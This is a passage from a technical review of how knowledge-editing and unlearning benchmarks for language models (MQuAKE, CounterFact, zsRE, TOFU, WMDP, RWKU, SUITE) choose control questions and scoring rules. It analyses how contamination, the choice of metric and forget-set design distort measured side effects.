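The paper's headline figure of 67% is the same 2,013 cases as a share of all 3,000. In a companion dataset about real changes over time, editing 100 cases affects 1,421 of 1,868, or 76%. A few edits can affect many cases because the benchmark uses only 37 relations and the most common fifth of entities, and many chains pass through the same facts.

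These counts are upper limits on the number of wrong answers. If the edit had made Haasan a citizen of Japan, the program would flag the question about his continent even though Asia would still be correct.

The errors also affected published results less than the largest percentages suggest. In the original protocol, researchers tested only the edited cases, so the listed answers to unedited cases could not lower any scores. The 998 conflicts did matter when researchers edited all 3,000 cases. The 67% figure matters to anyone who uses the unedited cases as a control set, as Zhong and colleagues recommend. An editing method then loses points for correctly applying Haasan's new citizenship to the question about his continent.

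Leaving out the unedited cases avoids this false damage, but it can hide real damage. After removing the conflicts, Zhong and colleagues tested the editor PokeMQA on the model Vicuna-7B. PokeMQA answered 30.8% of the edited cases it had trained on, but only 1.6% of the unedited ones. Their own editor, GWalk, answered 68.3% of the unedited cases in the same setting, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain PokeMQA's low score.

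#### How much the errors lowered the scores

Zhong and colleagues re-ran two editors on the original and repaired versions of the benchmark with Vicuna-7B. On the 3,000-case set, with 1,000 cases edited, the accuracy of MeLLo, an editor from the original MQuAKE paper, rose from 14.4% to 14.6%, while GWalk's rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. Contamination should lower a good editor's score more, because a weak editor would have got many of the affected questions wrong anyway.

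However, the repair also changed the questions. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, the original wording left out a step, for example by asking about the religion of the theologian Albert Mohler when the chain concerned the religion of his employer. A language model reworded all the questions for the new version. The companion set contains only one conflict between edits when all its cases are edited, yet MeLLo's score on it still rose from 30.8% to 44.4%. Almost all of that gain must come from other repairs, so contamination may not explain all of GWalk's 21 points either.

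#### Repairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues removed the 998 affected cases and called the remaining set MQuAKE-2002. This shortened the average chain from 3.0 steps to 2.7, presumably because a longer chain has more steps that another edit can change. The shorter chains also make the new set somewhat easier.

MQuAKE's second version resolves the conflicts between edited cases. However, Zhong and colleagues found that when 1,000 cases are edited, 1,591 of its 3,000 cases (53%) are unedited but still contain a step that the edits change. Researchers still use this version. *EtCon* (2025) samples 1,000 cases from it, but reports accuracy only on the edited facts and on multi-step questions that involve them, where the remaining problem matters less.

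Zhong and colleagues keep all the cases and hide conflicting edits one question at a time. Before the question about Haasan's continent, a program hides the edit to his citizenship. This works for editors that keep facts in an external memory, because the program can filter the memory. It doesn't work for editors that have already changed the model's weights, so the team provides a separate set of 6,334 cases for those.

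### When the questions are right but the score is wrong

The error in MQuAKE comes from what it treats as unrelated. Other errors come from how a test decides whether an answer has changed, and would remain even with a perfect list of neighbours.

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) scored the same editors on the same questions in three ways. The first checks whether each token of the expected answer is the model's most probable choice. The second compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, as CounterFact does. The third searches the model's freely generated text for the expected answer.

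On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT ranked first of four editors, with 86.6%, when the test compared two answers, third when it searched the text, and last when it checked tokens. On RippleEdits, the choice of score determined whether editing seemed to help. The unedited model had the lowest accuracy under the token check (35.3%) and the highest under the text search (54.3%). These figures combine questions about the edit with control questions, so they don't measure specificity alone.

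Searching the text for the expected answer can also count an accidental match as correct. In one example, Pohl and colleagues asked an edited model to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote that he had worked in the Italian Parliament, and a few sentences later that he was born in Rome, which was counted as correct. On a control question, a match like this would hide damage. Such matches become more likely as the model writes more text.

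Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in measures of whether an edit succeeds. Many tests use teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct tokens before it. An early mistake therefore doesn't carry over into later predictions, as it could if the model were writing its own answer. When the researchers let models answer freely and judged the full answers, average success on their benchmark fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. They also changed the prompt and the scoring rule, but they identify teacher forcing, together with cutting each answer to the expected length, as the main cause.

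### Comparing a model with an answer key

The most detailed criticism of specificity scores comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's control questions. A second language model judged that only about 33% of the responses agreed with the benchmark's answers, compared with 51% on CounterFact.

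Their first objection is that an answer key is a poor record of what the model said before the edit. If the model never gave the listed answer, the test can't show whether the edit changed its behaviour. Even when the model's answer agrees with the key, the wording may differ, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Among the zsRE responses that agreed with the key, only 0.5% matched it exactly.

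The second objection is that a model can often predict part of an answer from the words before it, whatever the question was. After reading "Massachusetts", for example, it is likely to predict "Institute of Technology". On the zsRE questions that the model got wrong, it still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly under teacher forcing, almost as many as the 40.6% on questions where its answer matched the answer key.

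Finally, these scores reduce a gradual change to a pass or a fail. Requiring an exact match is so strict that nearly every model fails. CounterFact's more lenient comparison passes any model that still gives the old answer a higher probability than the edit's new one.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model's predictions with the unedited model's instead of with an answer key. They use KL divergence, as CounterFact+ did, to compare the two models' predictions for the token that follows the question. They also use top-k overlap, which is easier to interpret. It is the share of the k most probable next tokens that are still in the top k after the edit. If 7 of the top 10 remain, the score is 70%. With k = 1, it is the share of questions for which the most probable token stays the same.

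To test these scores, they used an editor in which they could control how strongly it protects other knowledge. MEMIT chooses a weight change Δ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ · Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

Here W is the original weight matrix, kᵢ is the model's internal representation of the subject in edit i, and mᵢ is the output that would produce the new fact. The second sum measures how much the change disturbs a sample of other knowledge, kⱼ. A larger λ makes that disturbance count more. The researchers made 2,000 edits at once for each of five values of λ. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

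| λ | CounterFact: old answer beats new | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

Liu and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well each score tracks the strength of protection. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated. KL divergence and top-k overlap reached 1.00 on both benchmarks. CounterFact's comparison reached 0.87, and zsRE's token accuracy reached 0.60.

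The second of those figures understates the problem, because the paper ignores the sign of τ. On zsRE, token accuracy mostly rises as protection weakens, so more disruptive edits tend to score higher. Among ten editors, AdaEdit had the highest token accuracy on zsRE's control questions, 48.0%, compared with 38.6% for the unedited model. But the edited model's most probable next token matched the unedited model's on only 13.8% of those questions.

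CounterFact's comparison does better than the paper's overall criticism suggests. It also tracked protection closely on GPT-2 XL (0.97) and Qwen2.5-7B (1.00). Its main weakness on Llama-3 is that it changed by less than 3 points while top-1 overlap fell by 26 points.

The perfect results for the new scores follow partly from how the scores are defined. Each one compares the edited model with the unedited model, so the unedited model always gets the best possible score. There are also only six points to rank. A more independent test is whether a score ranks the ten editors in the same order on both benchmarks. The rank correlation (τ) between the benchmarks was 0.97 for top-1 overlap and 0.75 for KL divergence, but only 0.28 for exact match.

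The new scores can also show damage that isn't there, because they measure only the first token of the response. After an edit, a chat model might give the same answer as before but begin with the name itself instead of "The". This probably happened on zsRE. The share of exact matches rose from 0.2% to 5.2% at the usual value of λ, which suggests that thousands of short question-and-answer edits had made the model's replies shorter. Shorter replies may also explain why top-1 overlap fell further on zsRE's random questions than on CounterFact's neighbours, although edits should affect random questions less.

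A better score does not fix a badly chosen control set. Liu and colleagues kept the control questions of zsRE and CounterFact, so even perfect overlap on zsRE would be weak evidence that neighbours were undamaged. Contamination also remains a problem, because the answers to some control questions should change after an edit. If an edit correctly changes Kamal Haasan's citizenship to American and the model then places his country in North America, KL divergence rises and top-k overlap may fall, as they would after real damage. With an answer key, a researcher could replace Asia with North America. When the score only compares the model with its earlier self, there is no answer to replace, so the researcher has to notice that the edit affects the question and remove it from the control set.

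## How do unlearning benchmarks choose what the model must keep?

Unlearning usually aims to remove everything a model knows about a person, a series of books or a dangerous field, so researchers can't work out the controls from a single fact triple, as they can when an edit replaces one fact. Of three widely used benchmarks, TOFU tests the model on other people, WMDP on general knowledge, and RWKU on things connected with the target.

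### Other invented authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a language model on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers know exactly where the model learned about them. They can also train a second model on only the remaining authors, as a retraining reference that has never seen the forget set.

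TOFU has three control sets at increasing distances from the target. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives their sizes as 400 questions about other invented authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about the world in general.

Maini and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget ten invented authors with gradient difference, a method that raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Scores fell sharply for the other invented authors, less for real authors and hardly at all for world facts, so a test on world facts alone would have missed nearly all of the damage.

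This order doesn't prove that closeness of topic caused the damage. The model had learned about all the invented authors in the same short round of training, from questions in the same style, whereas it knew the real authors and the world facts from its original training. The shared round of training or the shared question style could have made the other invented authors easier to damage.

TOFU's summary score, model utility, also doesn't show which control set the model got worse on. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three for each set. A model that scores 0.9 on the six numbers for real authors and world facts but 0.45 on the three for invented authors has a utility of 0.675, the same as a model that scores 0.675 on all nine.

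Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* that TOFU's fictional authors have almost no connection with one another, whereas real people have relatives, employers and colleagues. To study connected data, they invented companies and the contracts between them. Company A had eight contracts, B had seven and C had one. Using five methods on three models, the researchers compared unlearning the contract between A and B with unlearning the one between A and C.

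A score that combines forgetting and retention was worse for the well-connected contract in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Much of the difference came from weaker forgetting, but in 11 comparisons the model also kept less about the other contracts. TOFU may therefore understate the side effects of unlearning a real person.

### A general exam

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The main test of what the model keeps is MMLU, a broad academic exam covering 57 subjects. Researchers often report a single average over those subjects, as *ICCU* (2026) does.

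Some of those subjects, including virology, college biology and computer security, are close to WMDP's targets. Others, such as US history, are distant. Suppose that every subject had the same number of questions, and that unlearning cut the virology score from 60% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, without changing the other scores. The MMLU average would fall by only 0.6 points. A researcher therefore has to report scores on the related subjects separately to detect damage to them.

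The same exam, MMLU, can show far more damage when the unlearning target is itself a school subject. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) tested Adaptive RMU, which pushes the model's activations on forget texts in a random direction and holds its activations on retain texts in place. Unlearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.1% to 55.0%.

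The researchers then used the same method to unlearn economics, law and physics, with the rest of MMLU as the control. This time the control score fell from 58.9% to 39.4%. The remaining subjects are probably more similar to economics or physics than to hazardous biology, but the forget texts also differed, so similarity may not explain the whole difference in results.

### Things linked to a famous person

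In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people as targets for unlearning. To find neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep, they followed the hyperlinks on each person's Wikipedia page and used popularity and GPT-4 to filter the linked entities. They wrote questions about these entities with GPT-4's help and kept the ones that Llama 3 8B could already answer. If the target is Stephen King, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

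The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 targets that the researchers unlearned one at a time. The first two columns show how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words.

| Method | Target | Neighbours | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 53.5 |
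| Gradient ascent: makes text about the target less probable | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 52.5 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO): a more stable form of gradient ascent | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 41.2 |
| Rejection tuning: trains the model to answer "I do not know" | 33.1 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| Direct preference optimization: trains the model to prefer made-up descriptions | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 | 25.8 |

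MMLU fell by less than 2 points for every method, while the neighbour score fell by 12 to 36. Distance from the target can't be the only reason for this difference, because two of the methods also lowered TriviaQA by more than 12 points, and its questions are no closer to the target than MMLU's. Choosing from four options is apparently easier for a damaged model than producing an answer.

Rejection tuning shows another effect of question format. It lowered the score on neighbours from 85.3 to 45.6 for ordinary questions, but only from 95.6 to 86.9 for fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model still had much of the knowledge but had probably learned to refuse questions.

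*RepSelect* (2026) uses RWKU's data with a different control set. It unlearns the first ten people on the list together and treats knowledge of the next ten as what the model must keep. Its "neighbour" questions are about the second ten, who may have no link to the targets, so its neighbour scores are not comparable with those from Jin and colleagues.

### Which connections make something a neighbour

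*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) distinguishes direct neighbours, which have a stated connection to the target, from indirect neighbours, which are only similar to it. In the paper's example, the target is Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence. Florence is a direct neighbour, and Leonardo Bruni, another Italian historian, is an indirect one. The paper also lists questions with the same sentence form, which the next section covers.

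| Rule | Used in | Effect in Varchi's case |
|---|---|---|
| The target's Wikipedia page links to it | RWKU, WPU | Includes Florence |
| Both pages link to each other, and both are about people | ELUDe | Excludes Florence |
| It is a person in the same profession | TOFU, and an extension of WPU | Includes Bruni, excludes Florence |

WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning) uses little-known people as targets. Bushipaka and colleagues added indirect neighbours to it by asking a language model to name, for each target, six people with a similar profession.

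Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) introduced ELUDe in *OPT-OUT*. For each of 20 famous targets, they selected ten people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from the target's page, favouring the most-viewed pages. Some people were selected for several targets, so there are 144 in all. Bushipaka and colleagues object that requiring a mutual link is too strict. Varchi's page links to the page about Florence, for example, but that page doesn't link to his. ELUDe would leave out Florence anyway, because it isn't a person.

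The mutual-link rule can also contaminate the questions that test what the model must keep. Each neighbour's page has to mention the target, and Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o turn every paragraph of that page into as many questions as possible. Some of those questions will be about the target unless someone removes them, and an ideal unlearning method would lose points on them.

Editing studies usually use control questions only for measurement. Many unlearning methods also train on a retain set, so the choice of neighbours affects the model as well as its score. Bushipaka and colleagues found that with two methods, the model forgot less when training protected indirect neighbours than when it protected direct ones. The researchers recommend using both kinds of neighbour.

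This double use can hide damage if the test covers only what the training protected. *RepSelect* trains on passages about ten people to preserve knowledge of them, then asks its neighbour questions about the same ten. Choi and colleagues set aside a tenth of their retain questions for testing, so the model can't pass by memorising the answers. But a random split probably leaves questions about the same 144 people in both parts, so the test gives little evidence about neighbours that the training did not protect.

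### Counting shared words

WMDP also supplies texts to forget and texts to retain. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes how the two sets differ. In biology, the forget texts are the research papers the questions were based on, and the retain texts are general biology papers, filtered by keyword to exclude the questions' topics. In cybersecurity, both sets come from the code-sharing site GitHub but were selected with different keywords.

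Dang and colleagues measured how many words the two sets share. For a retain text with m words, they computed

overlap = (1/|F|) · Σ_d (1/m) · Σᵢ 1[wᵢ occurs in d]

where F is the collection of forget texts, d is one of those texts, wᵢ is the i-th word of the retain text, and 1[…] is 1 when the condition holds, as before. They sampled 1,000 texts from each set, averaged the results, and repeated the count for pairs of adjacent words.

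| Field | Single words | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20.8% | 5.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 27.5% | 12.3% |

The biology figure means that a word from a retain text has about a 21% chance of occurring in a randomly chosen forget text, not that the sets share a fifth of their content. Words such as "the" and "of" raise the figure because they occur in nearly every English text, and so does the length of the forget texts.

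Dang and colleagues call the 20.8% overlap high, but they give no figure for unrelated texts to compare it with. It would be far above that baseline if Wikipedia articles shared 5% of their words with the biology forget texts, but only slightly above it if they shared 18%.

Even with a proper baseline, a count of shared words would not measure shared knowledge. "Lyon is south of Paris" and "Paris is south of Lyon" contain the same words, but only one is true. Two texts can also state the same fact in almost entirely different words.

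Training with WMDP's own retain texts gives a better indication that the sets are hard to separate. When Dang and colleagues protected the model with general Wikipedia text, Adaptive RMU lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 23.7%. When they switched to WMDP's retain texts, the score fell only to 62.6%. The MMLU score stayed at 57.6%, but this doesn't show that the method was precise, because it had removed almost no biology knowledge.

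They applied the method at 29 layers of the model. It removed most of the biology knowledge at only two of them, where the MMLU score also fell to about 30%. This fits their explanation that overlap makes unlearning harder. However, they kept the settings they had used with Wikipedia text, including a strong weight on preserving the retain texts. A lower weight might have allowed more forgetting.

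### Asking both kinds of question at once

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue that the forget and retain sets in existing benchmarks are too easy to tell apart. A real question can involve material from both. For example, should a model that has unlearned knowledge of biological weapons still say whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine? Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient is a dangerous toxin.

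Their benchmark, BLUR, joins one question from each set. For example, after unlearning Harry Potter, the model has to say what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and name the kingdom of Iorek Byrnison, a character in another series. Hu and colleagues took the original model's answer to the second question alone and measured how much of its wording appeared in the unlearned model's response. A score of 1 means the response contained all the words of that answer in the same order.

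| Target | Gradient ascent, retain question alone | Gradient ascent, both questions | NPO, retain question alone | NPO, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| RWKU | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| TOFU | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The score fell for all five tested methods on all four targets. On Harry Potter and RWKU, it usually fell to between a half and a third.

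But Hu and colleagues don't report how the original model scores on the combined questions, so the whole drop can't be counted as damage from unlearning. In one of their examples, the original model explains Euler's theorem in noticeably different words when it also has to answer a biology question, so it would lose points too. CounterFact+ had a similar problem, because its added sentence also lowered the scores of unedited models.

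The combined questions also test a different kind of overlap from the one in the Botox example. For RWKU, Hu and colleagues rejected the benchmark's own neighbours because unlearning might legitimately affect them. They instead asked GPT-4o for subjects unrelated to any of the 200 people, so the two halves of each question share only the prompt. These questions test whether mentioning the target disrupts an unrelated answer, but not whether the model still knows the target's neighbours.

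Hu and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that can't be split, such as how the Elder Wand from *Harry Potter* and the One Ring from *The Lord of the Rings* reflect the corrupting influence of power. A language model judged the answers, and more than 80% scored below 3 out of 5 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. They acknowledge that it is unclear what a model that has forgotten only Harry Potter should say.

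In another of their tests, which gave a clearer result, they replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term from WMDP's forget texts, leaving the correct answer unchanged. An algebra question, for example, might list a viral protein as an option. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% for RMU, the method on which Adaptive RMU is based, but changed by less than 2 points for gradient ascent and NPO. The small change for those two methods suggests that the altered questions aren't simply harder. RMU had apparently made the model less accurate when these terms appear, even in a question about algebra.

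### Requests to forget what the model never learned

Contamination can also come from the forget set. People who ask a company to remove their personal data can't see which details the model has memorised, so they may list facts it never learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when unlearning targets such facts.

One experiment targeted 20 of TOFU's invented authors, with 15 questions about each. The model learned the answers to ten of the questions about each author and was not trained on the other five. One forget set contained five of the learned questions per author. Another contained the same five plus the five unseen ones. The remaining 180 authors were the control. The table shows results after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

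| Forget set | Probability of correct answers: requested facts the model had learned | Probability of correct answers: control | Overlap with correct answers: control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| Learned facts only | 0.312 | 0.658 | 0.640 |
| Learned and never-learned facts | 0.292 | 0.412 | 0.609 |

Unlearning with either forget set removed the learned facts to about the same degree, but adding the others greatly reduced the probability the model gave to correct answers about the control authors. The model's written answers changed much less, with overlap falling only from 0.640 to 0.609, so the harm looks serious when measured by probability and slight when measured by overlap.

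Kim and colleagues explain the damage through gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises its error fastest. If g_F is the gradient for the forget set, g_R is the gradient for the control set and η is the size of the step, one step of gradient ascent changes the control error by approximately

Δ ≈ η · ⟨g_F, g_R⟩

The inner product ⟨g_F, g_R⟩ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. g_F overlapped little with g_R for facts the model had learned, and much more for facts it had never learned, where there was nothing specific to remove.

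The researchers then compared three ways of building a forget set without the original training data. In their own method, they prompt the model for information about the target, break its answers into fact triples and discard any triples the model doesn't repeat consistently. The table shows how much each forget set raised the error on the control set from its starting value of 0.45.

| Forget set | Requested facts the model had never been taught | Rise in control error |
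|---|---|---|
| Facts that a language model recalls freely | 91% | 3.53 |
| Facts collected as in RWKU | 68% | 0.31 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 54% | 0.11 |

The control error rose with the share of never-taught facts, but three forget sets are too few to establish a general relationship, and they differ in other ways, such as wording. The experiment with the 20 authors is better evidence of a cause because the researchers chose which facts the model learned.

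RWKU's results also show that side effects depend on the forget set. Jin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B, using either Wikipedia text about each target or text that the model had written itself. The target scores were almost the same, 41.4 with Wikipedia and 41.9 with the model's own text, but the neighbour scores were 68.1 and 79.0. The Wikipedia text may have contained facts that the model didn't know, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. It may also have contained facts about the neighbours, in which case the researchers were training the model to forget some of what they then tested it on.

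## Which kind of overlap best predicts damage?

The unlearning benchmarks choose neighbours by hyperlink or by profession because their designers expected those inputs to suffer most. Chang and Lee (2025) tested this in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* by comparing both kinds of neighbour with questions that resemble the forget set only in sentence form. Performance fell most on those questions.

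### Profession, connection and sentence form

Chang and Lee made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten famous people, using 150 questions about them (the forget set). They also built three control sets. The examples below are for a hypothetical case in which J. K. Rowling is one of the targets and the forget set includes a question about when she was born.

| Control set | Rule | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
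| Profession | The person does the same kind of work as a target | On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot? | 150 |
| Connection | The person's Wikipedia page and a target's link to each other | What was Emma Watson's first lead role? | 182 |
| Sentence form | The question follows the pattern of forget questions but names someone or something else | When was Nelson Mandela born? | 212 |

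To compare sentence forms, they had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organisations, titles and awards with the placeholder {X}. They then computed

similarity = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where s₁ and s₂ are two masked questions, |s| is the number of characters in s, and d is the Levenshtein distance. That distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. "When was {X} born?" and "Where was {X} born?" are two edits apart and the longer one has 19 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/19, or 0.89.

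Two questions count as having the same form if their similarity is at least 0.75, and different forms if it is 0.4 or less. The researchers looked for groups of three or more forget questions with the same form, then wrote new questions that followed each group's pattern. Questions in the other two control sets had to differ in form from the forget set. They kept only questions the model could answer before unlearning.

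They used four unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO, rejection tuning, and direct preference optimization with refusals as the preferred answers. More forgetting tends to do more harm, so they tuned each method to a similar level of forgetting, between 0.65 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this first experiment, no method trained on a retain set, so nothing protected the model's answers to the control questions.

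Each control set's score is the average of four measures: word overlap with the correct answer, similarity in meaning to the model's earlier answer, the probability of the correct answer, and a second model's judgement of whether the response agrees with the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each set lost.

| Method | Connection | Profession | Sentence form |
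|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.3 | 42.9 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 42.8 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
| Rejection tuning | 72.1 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
| Direct preference optimization | 76.0 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

The sentence-form set lost the most under every method, dropping 3 to 9 points more than the next-worst set. It also lost the most in all eight runs of a separate check on training settings. Connection and profession made little difference for three of the four methods. Losses were largest for questions that had the same form as the forget set and were also about a connected person or someone in the same profession.

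The comparison between methods is less reliable than the comparison between control sets. In the check on settings, a slightly higher learning rate raised direct preference optimization's forgetting score from 0.600 to 0.622 and its loss on the sentence-form set from 58% to 70%. Even with all the methods tuned to between 0.65 and 0.75 on the forgetting scale, small differences in forgetting could therefore accompany large differences in loss. The comparison between control sets avoids this problem because the three figures in each row of the table come from the same unlearned model.

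### Is it the form or the relation?

Questions with the same form usually ask about the same relation, so the similarity score can't separate the effects of the two. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" shares both its pattern and its relation, date of birth, with the question about Rowling. Unlearning may have made the model worse at giving dates of birth, however the question is worded. "What is {X}'s date of birth?" asks for the same fact as "When was {X} born?", but their similarity is just under 0.4, so they count as different in form.

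A paraphrase test by Chang and Lee gives some evidence. They had GPT-4o reword each control question in three ways and kept the questions that the original model answered correctly in all three wordings. Rewording should remove much of the shared form but leave the relation unchanged.

| Method | Different form: score lost (%) | Same form before rewording: score lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 49.3 | 55.8 |
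| NPO | 48.9 | 57.7 |
| Rejection tuning | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| Direct preference optimization | 79.4 | 82.6 |

The questions that originally shared the form still lost more. Chang and Lee conclude that shared syntax isn't the only cause and that the model is also sensitive to meaning. A shared relation would explain the result equally well.

This evidence is weaker than the main result because the two groups ended with almost the same scores. Under gradient ascent, for example, they finished at 0.313 and 0.310. The second group lost a larger share mainly because it started higher, at 0.702 compared with 0.617. In the main experiment, the sentence-form set also started highest, but it finished lowest under all four methods, so its higher starting score can't explain that result.

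Another test used questions of the same form about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. Under gradient ascent, these categories lost 79% to 84%, while questions about people lost 51%. All ten targets were people, so questions about people should have lost the most if similarity of topic mattered most.

This counts against topic as the main cause, but it isn't direct evidence for form, because form was the same in every category. The published scores appear to contain copying errors. Gradient ascent and NPO have the same scores in all four non-human categories, and direct preference optimization's score for people is identical to its forgetting score.

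The results on TOFU's invented authors are harder to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, the sentence-form set lost more there too. In the table, that set lost less under gradient ascent (35%, compared with 42% for questions of a different form about other authors), rejection tuning and direct preference optimization, and the two sets tied under NPO. The column headings may have been swapped, in which case the text is right. Either way, the experiment with real people is the better evidence, because each set here has only 34 questions.

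### Protecting one kind of neighbour

Chang and Lee then protected each control set in turn by adding it to the training, and tested the model on all three. They protected a set either by training on its correct answers or by using KL divergence to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones. The table averages the final scores over the four unlearning methods and, for runs that protected a set, over both kinds of protection. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.712, 0.727 and 0.770 on the three sets.

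| Set protected in training | Connection | Profession | Sentence form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.297 | 0.310 | 0.264 |
| Connection | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.276 |
| Profession | 0.297 | 0.301 | 0.286 |
| Sentence form | 0.330 | 0.349 | 0.365 |

On average, protecting sentence form helped all three sets the most, while protecting profession made almost no difference. But even the best result was less than half the original score. The sentence-form set was also the largest, which may partly explain why it helped most.

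### Sixteen tiers and three kinds of probe

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, by Peleg and colleagues, tests similarity of meaning, form and wording separately in a benchmark called SUITE. The four topics for a model to forget are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

For each topic, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to list subjects in order of their closeness to it, then checked the list by hand. The Challenger list has 16 tiers. Tier 0 covers the space shuttle Challenger, apart from the disaster. Tier 1 is the loss of the shuttle Columbia, tier 2 the Apollo 1 fire, tier 3 Chernobyl and tier 15 the International Space Station. The order is debatable, since the Apollo 11 mission is in tier 14, four tiers further away than the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

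Three more sets of questions test other kinds of overlap:

- **Shared form:** questions that follow the pattern of a forget question but concern something else, such as the one about Usain Bolt's 100 metres.
- **Shared words:** questions that use a word from the topic in another context, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean.
- **General knowledge:** questions such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

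The Bolt question separates form from relation better than the question about Mandela's birth. It has the same pattern as the question about how long after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, but it asks for a different kind of fact, a sprinter's time.

### Why the old test showed an improvement

Peleg and colleagues also built a simpler training set and test, modelled on an earlier benchmark of lesser-known historical facts. The model had to forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster and keep the answers to 125 questions from tiers 1 to 5. The simpler test then asked the same 125 questions in new words. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on this set with six unlearning methods and gave each model both tests. The table shows the percentage of control questions answered correctly.

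| Method | Old test: tiers 1–5 | New questions: tiers 1–5 | Tier 0 | Tiers 6–15 | Shared form | Shared words | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
| GradDiff | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 64.0 | 88.0 |
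| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 84.0 |
| JensUn++ | 24.1 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |

GradDiff (gradient difference) and PDU both aim to balance forgetting and retention, and PDU treats this as a constrained optimization problem. JensUn trains the model to refuse the forget questions and keep its original predictions on the retain questions. JensUn++ is the team's improved version of JensUn.

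The other columns show that GradDiff severely damaged the model, even though the model's score on the old test improved from 27.7% to 44.9%. The old test missed this damage for two reasons.

The old test reused the training questions. The model originally answered little more than a quarter of them correctly, but GradDiff trained it on the correct answers, so it learned them while it was forgetting the disaster. On new questions from the same five tiers, its score fell from 36.0% to 13.6%. Both tests cover the same topics, so reusing the questions probably accounts for most of the difference. NPO and PDU also train on correct answers, and their scores show the same pattern. NPO's score nearly tripled on the old test but fell by 15 points on new questions.

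The old test also lacked the questions on which the model's score fell most. After GradDiff, the model answered no tier 0 questions correctly. Its score fell from 36% to 6% on shared-form questions and from 70% to 42% on shared-word questions.

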